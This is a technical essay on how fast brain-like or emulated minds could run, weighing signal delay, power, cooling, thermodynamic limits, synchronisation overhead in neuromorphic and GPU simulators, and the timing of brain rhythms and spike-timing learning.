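The result holds only if everything else speeds up too. Spikes have to be k times shorter, synapses have to learn k times faster, and input from outside has to arrive k times faster. Some delays also have a minimum that engineers can't reduce. If the shortest possible delay between neurons j and i is mᵢⱼ, the fastest speed is:

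k(max) = the smallest value of dᵢⱼ / mᵢⱼ

A single slow connection can therefore hold back the whole machine, unless the network still works when some signals arrive late.

Fixed delays already limit simulations of the cortical microcircuit, which have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds of biological time. According to Senk and colleagues, a message between computers takes about 5 microseconds on an older network and 0.5 on a modern one. Those delays alone would limit a simulation to 20 times the brain's speed on the older network and 200 times on the modern one. GeNN is limited to about ten times the brain's speed because it has to start four pieces of work in each step, and starting each one took at least 2.5 microseconds on one GPU system.

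### The limit from signal travel

Even with perfect circuits, signals take time to cross the machine. The table compares the delay of a long connection in the brain with the shortest delay a machine could achieve.

| Machine | Delay in the brain | Delay in the machine | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized, copying a fast fibre | 1 ms (10 cm at 100 m/s) | 0.67 ns (10 cm) | 1.5 million |
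| Brain-sized, copying a slow fibre | 150 ms (15 cm at 1 m/s) | 1 ns (15 cm) | 150 million |
| 100-metre hall | 10 ms (15 cm at 15 m/s) | 0.5 µs (100 m) | 20,000 |
| 100-metre hall, with 0.5 µs of network delay | 10 ms | 1 µs | 10,000 |
| 100-metre hall, copying a fast fibre | 1 ms | 0.5 µs | 2,000 |

Signals travel at half the speed of light through the wires in the brain-sized machines, and at two-thirds the speed of light through the optical fibre in the hall. All the cables run straight, and the circuits at each end add no delay.

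The brain has both fast and slow fibres, so the fast ones set the limit. A brain-sized machine could run about 1.5 million times faster than a person, which supports Cannell's and Hanson's figure. A machine filling a hall could run 20,000 times faster only if its designers put closely linked neurons near each other. Any connection that takes 1 millisecond in the brain would have to be shorter than 10 metres. If even one such connection crossed the whole hall, the limit would fall to 2,000 times.

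To run a million times faster than a brain, a machine would have to shorten a 10-millisecond delay to 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels 2 metres through a fibre. At a billion times faster, a speed that Cannell also considered, the distance shrinks to 2 millimetres. He thought that such a mind could fit in a box the size of a desktop computer, but he gave the distance light travels in one cycle of a 100-gigahertz clock as 3 centimetres, when it is 3 millimetres.

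It may be hard to make a machine with enough circuits that small. One commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* proposed giving every connection its own multiplier, so that none has to wait for a shared one. Another calculated that, at the H100's density, 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about 2 square kilometres. A clock whose signal had to cross a kilometre could tick at most 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the brain's top firing rate. The first commenter replied that the chips wouldn't need to share a clock, and that each layer of the network could occupy its own cluster of chips. That would help if most signals travelled only to nearby chips.

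Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measured the problem with a single ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

For the brain, S is 0.1 metres divided by 100 metres a second and by a thousandth of a second, or 1, so a signal can cross the brain in about one firing time. If a machine's circuits speed up without the machine getting smaller, S rises and signals from distant parts take more cycles to arrive. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the extreme example of a machine the size of the Earth. A signal would need about 0.04 seconds to cross it, so it could act as a single unit only 25 times a second.

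Sandberg thought a large mind could cope with delays by working at several speeds. The human brain already does this, with fast, specialised circuits handling most perception and movement while slower processes supervise them. A machine that filled a hall might therefore have small regions that ran a million times faster than a brain, while decisions involving the whole machine took much longer.

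### The limit from power

At present, electricity would limit the speed of a brain-sized machine long before signal travel did. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, puts the number of synapses in the human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and the average firing rate at 0.7 spikes a second. That gives very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. BrainScaleS-1 used up to 12 nanojoules for each event, so a full-sized brain with the same efficiency would need:

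10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events per second × 12 × 10⁻⁹ joules = 1.2 to 12 megawatts

This is the power needed at human speed. A machine that runs k times faster handles k times as many events each second, so it needs k times the power. At 1,000 times human speed, it would need 1.2 to 12 gigawatts, as much as one to twelve large power stations produce. At 20,000 times human speed, which signal travel would allow in a large hall, it would need 24 to 240 gigawatts.

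The table compares this with more efficient hardware. The last column shows the speed a machine could reach on 300 megawatts, the power of xAI's Colossus.

| Energy per synaptic event | At human speed | 1,000 times faster | Speed-up on 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nJ (BrainScaleS-1) | 1.2–12 MW | 1.2–12 GW | 25–250 |
| 6.8 pJ (Hala Point's maximum rating) | 0.7–7 kW | 0.7–7 MW | 44,000–440,000 |
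| 20–200 fJ (human brain, 20 W in total) | 20 W | 20 kW | 15 million |

The first two rows differ by a factor of nearly 1,800, so any forecast of speed depends on which is closer to reality. Hala Point's figure is its maximum power divided by the most synapses Intel says it can process each second, which is the best case for a chip. BrainScaleS-1's figure comes from running a model of cortex, but on chips made with a 1999 process. No machine has run a brain-sized network with realistic wiring at near Hala Point's rated efficiency.

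The calculation also assumes the energy per event stays the same at every speed. Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, which uses more energy per switch, so a very fast machine would do worse than the table shows. A slow one might too, because circuits use some power even when idle.

Moving weights from separate memory could use even more power. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that a GPU simulating a brain would use 3 kilojoules per cycle just to read 10¹⁵ bits of weights across about 3 centimetres. At 100 cycles a second, that is 300 kilowatts. Running the simulation a thousand times faster would take 300 megawatts, as much as Colossus. This is a strong reason to keep memory beside the processors if speed is the goal.

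Cannell also pointed out that holding one brain-sized network in memory would take about 1,000 GPUs, which could do enough arithmetic to run 1,000 copies of it. Hanson expected the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. One mind at a thousand times human speed would cost about as much as a thousand minds at human speed, so an owner would choose the fast mind only for work that a thousand slower ones couldn't share. Hanson expected a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a person, far below the speed he thought possible.

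### Small machines are harder to cool

Signals cross a smaller machine faster, but it has less surface through which to lose heat. Cannell calculated that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at the brain's speed would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. If the machine were the size of a brain, its surface would be hotter than the sun's at the highest speed.

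The obvious solution is to make the machine larger, which slows its signals. A simple model shows how far this would work. Suppose that the machine is a sphere of radius r, and that its longest connection crosses the whole sphere and has a delay D of 10 milliseconds in the brain. Signals move at speed c, two-thirds of the speed of light. The machine uses power P at human speed, and cooling removes q = 1 megawatt from each square metre of the sphere's surface. (Nvidia's H100 gives off about 0.86 megawatts for each square metre of chip.) There are then two limits on the speed-up k:

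- from signals: k ≤ D × c / (2r)
- from heat: k ≤ 4πr² × q / P

A smaller radius relaxes the first limit and tightens the second. The best radius is the one at which they are equal, which gives:

k³ = π × q × (D × c)² / P

| Power at human speed | Maximum speed-up | Radius | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | 860,000 | 1.2 m | 17 MW |
| 1.2 MW | 22,000 | 46 m | 26 GW |
| 12 MW | 10,000 | 98 m | 120 GW |

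Because of the cube root, efficiency affects maximum speed less than one might expect. The machine in the second row uses 60,000 times as much power at human speed as the first, but its maximum speed is only 39 times lower. Heat therefore doesn't rule out very high speeds even for inefficient hardware, but power supply is a problem because nobody would supply one machine with 26 gigawatts.

The model underestimates how much heat could be removed, because it assumes that all the heat leaves through the outer surface. Hanson imagined cities of ems in which branching pipes carried coolant through the hardware and took up about half the volume. Such pipes would remove more heat but also push the circuits farther apart.

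### Landauer's limit

Engineers might make hardware much more efficient, so it is worth knowing how little energy physics requires. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. That reduces the disorder inside the computer, so by the second law of thermodynamics the computer has to add at least as much disorder to its surroundings, as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

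E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

At Landauer's limit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, or 7 to 70 million for each synaptic event. A synaptic event seems unlikely to need so many. If 1,000 were enough, 10¹⁵ events a second would require only 3 milliwatts, and a machine a million times faster would require 3 kilowatts. Landauer's limit would therefore not prevent a million-fold speed-up, although it would rule out much more extreme designs. Sandberg calculated that a computer erasing 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre, 10¹⁵ times a second, would give off 2.8 megawatts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

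A computer can in principle avoid even this energy loss by never erasing anything. Such a reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Sandberg noted that it would still have to erase bits to correct its errors, and that it couldn't undo its exchanges with an unpredictable outside world. Hanson expected ems to run on partly reversible hardware that would need much less energy than a brain at the same speed.

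### How close is the brain to the limit?

Yudkowsky has argued that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Cannell disagreed, and estimated that it uses within about a factor of ten of that minimum. If Cannell is right, engineers can't expect to run a brain on much less than 20 watts.

Cannell argued that reliably storing and erasing a bit takes about 50 times as much energy as Landauer's minimum. For his estimate, he also assumed that a synapse does the equivalent of an eight-bit multiplication using around 100,000 charged particles, and that signals lose energy along every nanometre of wire. On these assumptions, the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt and its synapses 0.1 to 1 watt.

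*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each of these energy requirements. A computer can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, so reliability doesn't have to raise the energy used to erase it. By Landauer's rule, a digital eight-bit multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analogue one takes about 6,000. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for instance, carries its data any distance without using energy. *Resistive heat loss is not the same as heat loss from Landauer's* likewise objects that Landauer's limit applies to each bit, not to each nanometre of wire.

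Cannell replied that he had only meant conventional computers, which erase bits freely and lose energy in their wires. That claim is much weaker because it depends on what engineers can build, not on a law of physics. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the fundamental limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert made a similar point about sending one bit along an axon, though he noted that cells build proteins very efficiently.

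Measurements of the brain give mixed support to Cannell's narrower claim. Katti and colleagues report that the cortex's grey matter uses about 1.67 watts for communication, not far from the 1 watt he calculated for the whole brain's wiring. But they put computation at 0.05 watts, less than his minimum for the synapses. He and they may be counting different things as computation. If not, real synapses use less energy than Cannell thought possible, perhaps because most are less precise than eight bits.

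The dispute matters less for speed than it first appears, because even if 20 watts is the minimum for a brain, a machine with that efficiency could run a million times faster on 20 megawatts, a fifteenth of what Colossus uses. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* argued that a machine as capable as a person would be affordable even if it used 1,000 times the brain's power. That much power would cost about $2 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

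The limit matters more for a whole society of fast minds. *Henson On Ems* describes a scenario by Keith Henson in which 30 million ems share an undersea sphere 300 metres in radius and think a million times faster than people. The sphere uses a terawatt, or 33 kilowatts per em. At human speed, each em would use 0.033 watts, about 1/600 of what a brain uses. If Cannell is right about conventional hardware, Henson's ems would need more exotic hardware.

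### Energy for the same task

Language models can be compared with people more directly, because both can produce text. Olin-Ammentorp divided the brain's 20 watts by a typical speaking rate of 200 words a minute, which gives 6 joules per word. Twelve language models, running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, generally used less energy per word. The brain's figure includes the energy for everything else it does during speech, such as seeing and controlling the body, and the models' figures leave out the energy used to train them. The comparison also treats a word from a model as equal to a word from a person.

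For an estimate of speed, the most important qualification is that the models were serving many users at once. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula, in which b is the number of requests in a batch:

energy per token = m + c / b

Loading the weights takes energy c, which is shared among all the requests in a batch, and each request adds its own energy m. A larger batch uses less energy per token, but each user waits longer for the next token. A single mind running as fast as possible would be a batch of one, so it would use the full c for every token.

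The brain is efficient without batching because its synapses store their own weights. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest of the 170 AI chips and systems he surveyed has 288 gigabytes of memory. A machine that matched the brain's efficiency while running much faster would need a similar amount of memory to the brain, all of it close to the circuits that use it.

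## Theory and measurement: the cost of keeping many parts in step

A machine with enough power and memory could still be slow if its processors spent most of their time waiting for each other. They have to wait because a neuron's behavior depends on when spikes reach it. Suppose neuron A fires and its spike should reach neuron B 1.5 milliseconds later. If the processor simulating B has already simulated past that moment, B may have fired when it shouldn't have, and its own spikes may be on their way to thousands of other neurons. Such errors spread quickly through a spiking network. Most digital machines prevent them by dividing time into short steps and starting each step only when all the spikes it needs have arrived.

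### One step of a simulation

A typical step has four parts:

1. Each processor updates the voltages of its neurons, using the input due in that step.
2. When a neuron crosses its threshold, the processor sends out a packet that identifies the neuron.
3. The processors wait at a barrier until all of them have finished and every packet has arrived.
4. Each processor looks up which of its neurons the spikes should reach, and adds the input to a buffer that has a slot for each future step. If a step is 0.1 milliseconds, a spike with a delay of 1.5 milliseconds goes into the slot 15 steps ahead.

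The waiting can take longer than the useful work. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, describe the cluster of 35 FPGAs that ran the cortical microcircuit 20 times faster than the brain, at 4.9 microseconds a step. When they shrank the model to 77 neurons, a thousandth of its full size, each step still took 3 microseconds, which is 34 times faster than the brain. So about 60% of the original step depended little on the number of neurons, and most of that time went on synchronisation messages between boards. A single FPGA, with no other board to wait for, ran the 77 neurons 124 times faster than the brain.

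### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra processors can speed up a fixed job. Suppose the job takes one unit of time on one processor, and a fraction s of it is serial, meaning that only one processor at a time can work on it. On N processors, the serial part still takes s, while the rest takes (1 − s)/N. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

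speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 0.1% of the work is serial, s is 0.001, and the speed-up can never reach 1,000:

| Processors | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 909 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 |

The last 990,000 processors add less than 10% to the speed.

John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people usually use a larger machine to solve a larger problem. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time on N processors, and that the serial part takes s of it. During the remaining 1 − s, all N processors are working, so a single processor would need N × (1 − s) to do the same work. This gives Gustafson's law:

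speed-up = s + N × (1 − s)

With s at 0.001, a million processors now give a speed-up of 999,000. The two laws are consistent because s is a share of a different job in each. In Gustafson's case, the parallel work has grown about a million times and the serial work hasn't grown, so the serial part is a billionth of the total work.

For a brain-like machine, Gustafson's law applies to running a larger brain at the same speed, while Amdahl's law applies to running the same brain faster. This explains why Feng and colleagues could enlarge their model and their supercomputer 128-fold with little loss of speed, but gained less speed than they hoped when they added computers without enlarging the model.

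Al Hafiz and Podobas found the same difficulty on a small scale. They ran half of the cortical microcircuit on one FPGA and then on two. The simulation was only 1.43 times faster on two, and a 32% faster clock in that version could account for most of the gain. The energy for each synaptic event rose from 49 to 84 nanojoules.

### Végh's argument that brain-like machines must stay small

János Végh (2020), in *Which scaling rule applies to large Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that the cost of communication limits machines that imitate the brain to little more than "toy" size. His argument runs roughly as follows:

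1. By Amdahl's law, the serial part of a job limits how many processors are worth using.
2. Communication belongs to the serial part, because a processor can't start work until its inputs arrive.
3. Neurons do very little calculation between messages, and a layer of m neurons that feeds another m has to send m² messages.
4. The messages have to queue for a shared connection, called a bus.
5. Adding processors therefore soon stops helping, and eventually makes the machine slower.

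He expected engineers to admit before long that they couldn't build large AI systems on the old architectural principles.

Végh was right that communication matters. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) also identifies the exchange of spikes between computers as the main bottleneck in large simulations, on both GPUs and ordinary processors. He was also right that Gustafson's formula leaves out the time spent on communication, which may grow with the size of the machine.

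But he assumed far more messages than a machine has to send. If a layer of 1,000 neurons feeds another 1,000, there are a million connections but only 1,000 new values in each step. A chip that holds the whole second layer needs to receive only those 1,000 values to do a million multiplications. Making the layers larger increases the arithmetic faster than the communication. Large machines also don't put all their messages on one bus. SpiNNaker, for example, has a router on every chip, so packets in different parts of the machine can travel at the same time.

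Végh's way of estimating the serial fraction is another weak point. He took a computer's efficiency E, which is its measured speed divided by its theoretical maximum, and worked backwards through Amdahl's law:

serial fraction = (1 − E) / (E × (N − 1))

This formula counts anything that lowers efficiency as serial work. For example, a computer might have 1,000 processors that never wait for each other, but each runs at 2% of its maximum speed because its own memory is slow. The formula gives a serial fraction of 4.9%, which implies that no number of these processors could be more than about 20 times as fast as one processor at full speed. In fact, a million of them would be 20,000 times as fast.

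He also claimed that Gustafson's law contains an arithmetic error because it leaves out the time that the other processors spend idle during the serial part. Leaving it out is correct, because speed-up compares how long two machines take, and a single processor doing the whole job would have no other processors sitting idle.

Végh's main evidence about brain simulation came from van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018). *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* tested two simulators on a model of a cortical microcircuit with about 80,000 neurons. Végh wrote that both simulators stalled at 80,000 neurons, thousands of times fewer than their designers had intended, but that number was the size of the model the team had chosen to run. One of the simulators, NEST, had already handled networks with trillions of synapses on larger computers. NEST's speed on this fixed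 model did level off at about three times slower than the brain, after which adding computers no longer helped.

The growth of GPU-trained networks has since refuted the limit on size. Végh cited a 2016 finding by Keuper and Pfreundt that training stopped getting faster after a few dozen computers. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 GPUs. The final model that Hoffmann's team trained in 2022 took nearly 6 × 10²³ operations, which would take a single H100 almost 50 years at typical efficiency, so a great many chips must have worked on it together.

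Keuper and Pfreundt's finding applies to a job of fixed size. AI companies avoided the problem largely by training larger networks and processing more examples at once, which gave each chip more to do between messages. This doesn't work as well for making a single mind think faster, because each step of its thinking depends on the last. Végh's argument therefore doesn't establish a limit on how large a brain-like machine can be, but part of it still applies to how fast one can run.

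### The time available for each step

At 100 times the brain's speed, a machine has one microsecond for each step of the microcircuit. With the message delays that Senk and colleagues give, communication alone would take five times that long on an older network and half that long on a modern one.

GPUs have a similar problem even when no network connects them. GeNN can't go much beyond ten times the brain's speed because its four kernel launches together take 10 microseconds in every step, and a GPU with twice as many arithmetic circuits would have the same limit. A program that needed only one launch per step could in principle run at up to 40 times the brain's speed.

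Cables that carry more data wouldn't help much either. The microcircuit produces only about 25 spikes in an average step, and neuroAIx uses 16 bytes for each, so its total output is about 400 bytes per step. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) likewise reports that on typical supercomputers, the limit is how long a message takes to arrive, not how much data the network can carry.

On neuroAIx, a message between two boards takes about 0.8 microseconds, and each step needs two rounds of messages. A step lasts 3 microseconds even with hardly any neurons, and the messages take up more than half of that. This makes it harder to believe Senk's projection that smaller transistors could take such machines to 100 times the brain's speed. Engineers would also have to cut the fixed time per step to less than a third of its current length to leave time for the neurons.

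### Ways to wait less, and what they cost

Some waiting is easy to remove. *Continuous benchmarking* describes a simulation program that used to limit the size of its message buffers. When the spikes didn't fit in one message, the program sent them in several rounds, and after each round all the threads waited for the slowest to finish its deliveries. The new version enlarges the buffers and sends all the spikes at once. This uses some extra memory, but the program shrinks the buffers again when the network is quiet.

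A more powerful method is to exchange spikes less often. If every connection between two computers has a delay of at least one millisecond, a spike sent now can't affect the other computer for ten steps, so both can run ten steps between exchanges. With messages of 0.5 microseconds, this would raise the maximum speed from 200 times the brain's to 2,000 times.

However, a single fast connection can spoil the arrangement. In the microcircuit, some delays are only one step long. Feng and colleagues report an average delay of 76 steps in their simulation of a whole brain, but the shortest is also one step. A designer could put neurons with short delays between them on the same chip and let only slow connections cross between chips. That should suit a brain, where connections between distant neurons usually have longer delays, but it would be much harder for the microcircuit, whose connections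 are random and have no spatial layout.

*OACM* (2026) describes a simulator that runs ahead before all the spikes have arrived, and goes back to correct its work if a late one changes the result. This saves time when few corrections are needed. But the machine has to be able to restore its earlier state, and slow messages increase the work it has to redo.

Another approach replaces the global barrier with local synchronization. On neuroAIx, each board waits only for the boards it is directly linked to, and can't get ahead of them by more than the shortest delay in the network, so a sudden burst of spikes on one board doesn't immediately stop all the others. *AIGOR* (2026) proposes something similar for a chip on which every core currently exchanges a message with every other core in each step. With 1,000 cores, that is almost a million messages per step. If each core waited for only four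 neighbours, it would be 4,000.

Each round of local agreement guarantees only that a spike has crossed one link. A spike on neuroAIx may have to cross two links within a single step, so the cluster needs two rounds per step. Kauth's team can make it run faster by using fewer rounds, but some spikes may then arrive late, and the results may no longer be exact or repeatable.

Event-driven chips can work without barriers, because their cores handle each spike when it arrives. Yousefzadeh reports that in SENECA and several other designs, the network on the chip was never the bottleneck, because the cores took much longer to process a spike than the network took to deliver it. This may not hold for larger machines, because a network that connects thousands of chips is much slower than one inside a single chip.

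Routing spikes takes up memory on these chips. On one of them, NeuronFlow, the routing tables fill about a quarter of the memory. TrueNorth needs only 26 bits per neuron for routing, but each neuron can then send its spikes to only one core. Végh also makes the fair objection that without a barrier, if a core handles spikes in the order they arrive, congestion can change that order and so change the result. This might not matter for a network that has learned to tolerate some disorder, but it would be a problem for a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment.

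Analogue machines such as BrainScaleS-1 have no steps and no barrier, because the physics of their circuits sets their timing. But they can't pause for a late spike. At 10,000 times the brain's speed, a biological delay of 1.5 milliseconds becomes 0.15 microseconds. If BrainScaleS-1 sent spikes to another wafer over a link as slow as neuroAIx's, they would arrive after 8 milliseconds of biological time. An analogue machine larger than one wafer will need much faster links, or it will have to keep its fast connections on a single wafer.

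### SpiNNaker's fixed timetable

SpiNNaker avoids the barrier by tying its steps to real time. Its designers wanted it to control robots, which requires answers on time, and planned for steps of one millisecond and about 1,000 inputs per neuron. Each core has its own timer and starts a new step whenever the timer goes off. If all the timers agree, the cores stay in step without checking whether the others have finished. But a core that finishes early still has to wait for its timer, and a core that runs late loses spikes.

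The microcircuit was much harder to simulate than the networks SpiNNaker's designers had planned for. It needs time steps a tenth as long, and van Albada and colleagues put the number of inputs at nearly 10,000 per neuron. They estimated that a core would need 2 million clock cycles to simulate each millisecond of biological time, but a core runs only 200,000 cycles in a millisecond. Other overheads roughly doubled the time, so they ran the machine 20 times slower than the brain to avoid losing spikes.

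*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* describes how a later team fitted each step into 100 microseconds. The cores that update neurons finish within the first 70 microseconds. Other cores receive the spikes and have until about 90 microseconds into the step to process them. They then discard any spikes that are left and use the remaining time to pass on their results.

Spikes come in bursts, so the machine must be designed to handle more than the average load. In an average step, the microcircuit's excitatory neurons produce 17 spikes and its inhibitory neurons 8, but the peaks in the sample the team examined were 55 and 38. One of the receiving cores could handle about 26 spikes in a step. Overall, the machine lost 0.76% of synaptic events when the model had random background input, and 2.98% when the input was constant.

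The network's overall statistics still matched those from NEST, which suggests that this kind of model can tolerate a few missing spikes. The match doesn't show that a network doing a difficult task could tolerate them, since the microcircuit doesn't perform one.

SpiNNaker's timers drift apart because each board has its own crystal, and the crystals tick at slightly different rates, so one core sends out a correction every two seconds. This kept the 12 boards within 5 microseconds of each other, which is a twentieth of a step at the brain's speed but would be five steps at 100 times that speed. Starting every core at the same moment also congests the network, because the cores all send their spikes together. Van Albada's team had to make each core wait a random time at the start of each step and then space out its packets.

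### Which limits grow with the machine

Launch overhead, slow message software and inaccurate timers are engineering problems that better designs can reduce, and they don't necessarily get worse in a larger machine. The time spent waiting for the slowest processor grows with the size of the machine, but slowly. If processing times vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the slowest of 35 boards takes about 2.1 standard deviations longer than average, and the slowest of a million takes about 4.9. Bursts of activity that affect many boards at once could be a bigger problem.

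neuroAIx sends every spike to every board, which would be unworkable in a large machine. A brain's 86 billion neurons, firing 0.7 times a second on average, would send each board about a terabyte a second even at human speed. neuroAIx's links carry less than a thousandth of that. Kauth and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a large machine should send spikes only where they are needed.

The number of links a spike has to cross also grows, at a rate that depends on how the chips are connected. The table assumes that each link takes 0.5 microseconds, the delay each SpiNNaker router adds, and that the grids wrap around at the edges. The last column shows the maximum speed if the farthest connections have a delay of 10 milliseconds in the brain.

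| Network | Links to the farthest of 1,000 chips | Links to the farthest of 1 million chips | Time to cross 1 million chips | Maximum speed with 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 500 | 500,000 | 250 ms | 25 times slower than the brain |
| Flat grid | 32 | 1,000 | 0.5 ms | 20 times faster |
| Three-dimensional grid | 15 | 150 | 0.075 ms | 130 times faster |

A ring such as Al Hafiz and Podobas's is simple to build and extend, but it would be far too slow for a machine with a million chips. That is roughly how many Loihi 2 chips a brain's synapses would need at Intel's rating. Faster routers would raise all three speeds. Extra long-distance links would help too, but they take a lot of cable. Each board in neuroAIx has a direct link to the ten others in its row and column. With the same layout in a square of a million boards, each board would need 1,998 links.

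Smaller transistors can also speed up a brain-sized machine, even if the delay on each link stays the same, because denser chips mean the machine needs fewer of them. If each chip held ten times as many neurons and synapses, 100,000 chips would be enough, and the flat grid's limit would rise from 20 to 63 times the brain's speed.

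## Timing in living brains and in machines that act in the world

Some neuroscientists think the brain's many millisecond-long delays are useful, whereas engineers treat delay as a drawback. If intelligence depends on these delays, a machine might have to run near human speed even though its circuits could go much faster. The outside world could also slow a machine down, because people, motors and chemical reactions take time to respond.

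### Large and small brains keep similar rhythms

Groups of neurons often become easier and then harder to excite in a regular cycle, largely because inhibitory neurons repeatedly quiet the cells around them. These cycles are the brain's rhythms. The slowest last more than 100 seconds, and the fastest repeat more than 100 times a second. A spike has more effect if it arrives while the receiving neurons are easy to excite, so signals between distant regions need to arrive on time.

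Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013), in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, compared the brain rhythms of mammals whose brains differ up to 17,000-fold in volume and found that the rhythms vary surprisingly little. The rhythms that link the cortex with the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, are essentially identical across species. The table includes theta, the rhythm that varies most, and some ways in which large brains compensate for their size.

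| | Small brains | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Theta rhythm in the hippocampus, a region important for memory | 6–10 cycles a second (rodents) | 1–4 cycles a second |
| Ripples, the hippocampus's fastest rhythm | 160–180 cycles a second (mice) | 110 cycles a second |
| Speed at which slow waves spread across the cortex | 0.02–0.1 m/s (rats) | 1.2–7 m/s |
| Distance between the two hemispheres' matching regions | 5–10 mm (mice) | 70–140 mm |
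| White matter (long axons) as a share of the neocortex | 6% (hedgehogs) | over 40% |

Timing is harder in a larger brain because signals have farther to travel. At 5 metres a second, a signal crosses between a mouse's hemispheres in 1 to 2 milliseconds, but would take 14 to 28 milliseconds in a human. One cycle of the gamma rhythm, which helps distant regions work together, lasts only about 12 to 33 milliseconds, so a signal with the human delay could easily arrive at the wrong part of the cycle.

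Large brains deal with this by growing some very thick axons. In axons insulated with myelin, signal speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter. Most axons joining the human hemispheres are less than 0.8 micrometres thick, but the thickest 0.1% can exceed 10 micrometres, which makes them more than 12 times faster. That nearly cancels the 14-fold increase in distance. Only a few axons are this thick because thickening them all would make the brain far larger. The average crossing time therefore still rises steeply with brain size, while the fastest rises only a few-fold.

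Buzsáki and colleagues conclude that evolution has prioritized timing over most other features of the brain. They argue that neurons can change their timing, citing breathing, another rhythm the nervous system produces, which ranges from one breath every two minutes in large aquatic mammals to 100 a minute in mice. But breathing has to suit body size, while the cortex of every mammal consists of similar cells, which might produce similar rhythms even if the exact frequencies had no use.

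The thick axons are better evidence, because they take up a lot of space and would be a waste if late signals did no harm. The connections between the hemispheres also clearly matter for synchrony. The slow rhythms of the two sides run largely independently in mice born without these connections and in cats after surgeons cut them.

Evidence from illness is weaker. People with schizophrenia, even those who haven't been treated, have weaker gamma rhythms when they try to recognise a face in a stark black-and-white picture. But schizophrenia also changes the brain's chemistry and wiring, so the weaker rhythms may be a symptom rather than a cause of the patients' difficulties.

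The theta rhythm suggests that the brain can tolerate some change in its timing. The rhythm runs at 6–10 cycles a second in rodents, 4–6 in carnivores and 1–4 in humans, yet humans have good memories. It may be slower in some species because the hippocampus works as a single unit and a larger one needs longer axons.

### Hofman's limit on brain size

Thick axons take up room, and this may limit how large a brain can usefully become. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that a primate brain would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a human's. His argument runs roughly as follows:

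1. If every processing unit in a brain connected to every other, U units would need U × (U − 1) connections. Doubling the units would roughly quadruple the connections.
2. Brains avoid most of this growth by connecting each unit to a smaller share of the others. Even so, when a primate's brain doubles in volume, its white matter grows about 2.4-fold.
3. Signals in a larger brain also have farther to travel, so its units work together more slowly.
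4. Beyond some size, the longer delays and poorer connections cost more than the extra neurons add.

Hofman got the figure of 3,500 cubic centimetres by extrapolating the growth of the primate cortex, not by calculating delays. He found that the rest of the brain would reach its largest volume when the whole brain measured 3,575 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, the cortex would leave less room for everything else, and at about 8,750 cubic centimetres it would leave none. Elephants and some whales have brains larger than 3,500 cubic centimetres, so the limit can apply only to a brain with a primate's layout.

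Hofman also reports a 1995 model by Cochrane and colleagues that does include signal speed. In this model, the best brain size is about twice that of the human brain, and the human brain performs 20 to 30% below the best possible level. If the model is right, evolution could have made us only a little cleverer with the same kind of neurons.

An electronic machine would largely avoid this limit. According to Hofman, the brain's fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. In 5 milliseconds, a signal in an optical fibre travels 1,000 kilometres. A machine that ran at human speed could therefore fill a large building without its cables adding significant delay. Only a much faster machine would face the same trade-off between size and delay.

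### Spike timing and learning

Delays also affect what a brain learns. Under a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if its incoming spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if the spike arrives shortly afterwards. The rule strengthens inputs that could have helped to cause the firing. A common version is:

- if the spike arrives first: change in strength = +A × e^(−Δt/τ)
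- if the neuron fires first: change in strength = −A × e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the gap between the two events, A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds and neuron X fires 10 milliseconds before neuron Y. If X's spike takes 2 milliseconds to reach Y, as it might in a small brain, it arrives 8 milliseconds before Y fires and the synapse strengthens by 67% of A. If it takes 25 milliseconds, as it might in a large brain with slow axons, it arrives 15 milliseconds after Y fires and the synapse weakens by 47% of A.

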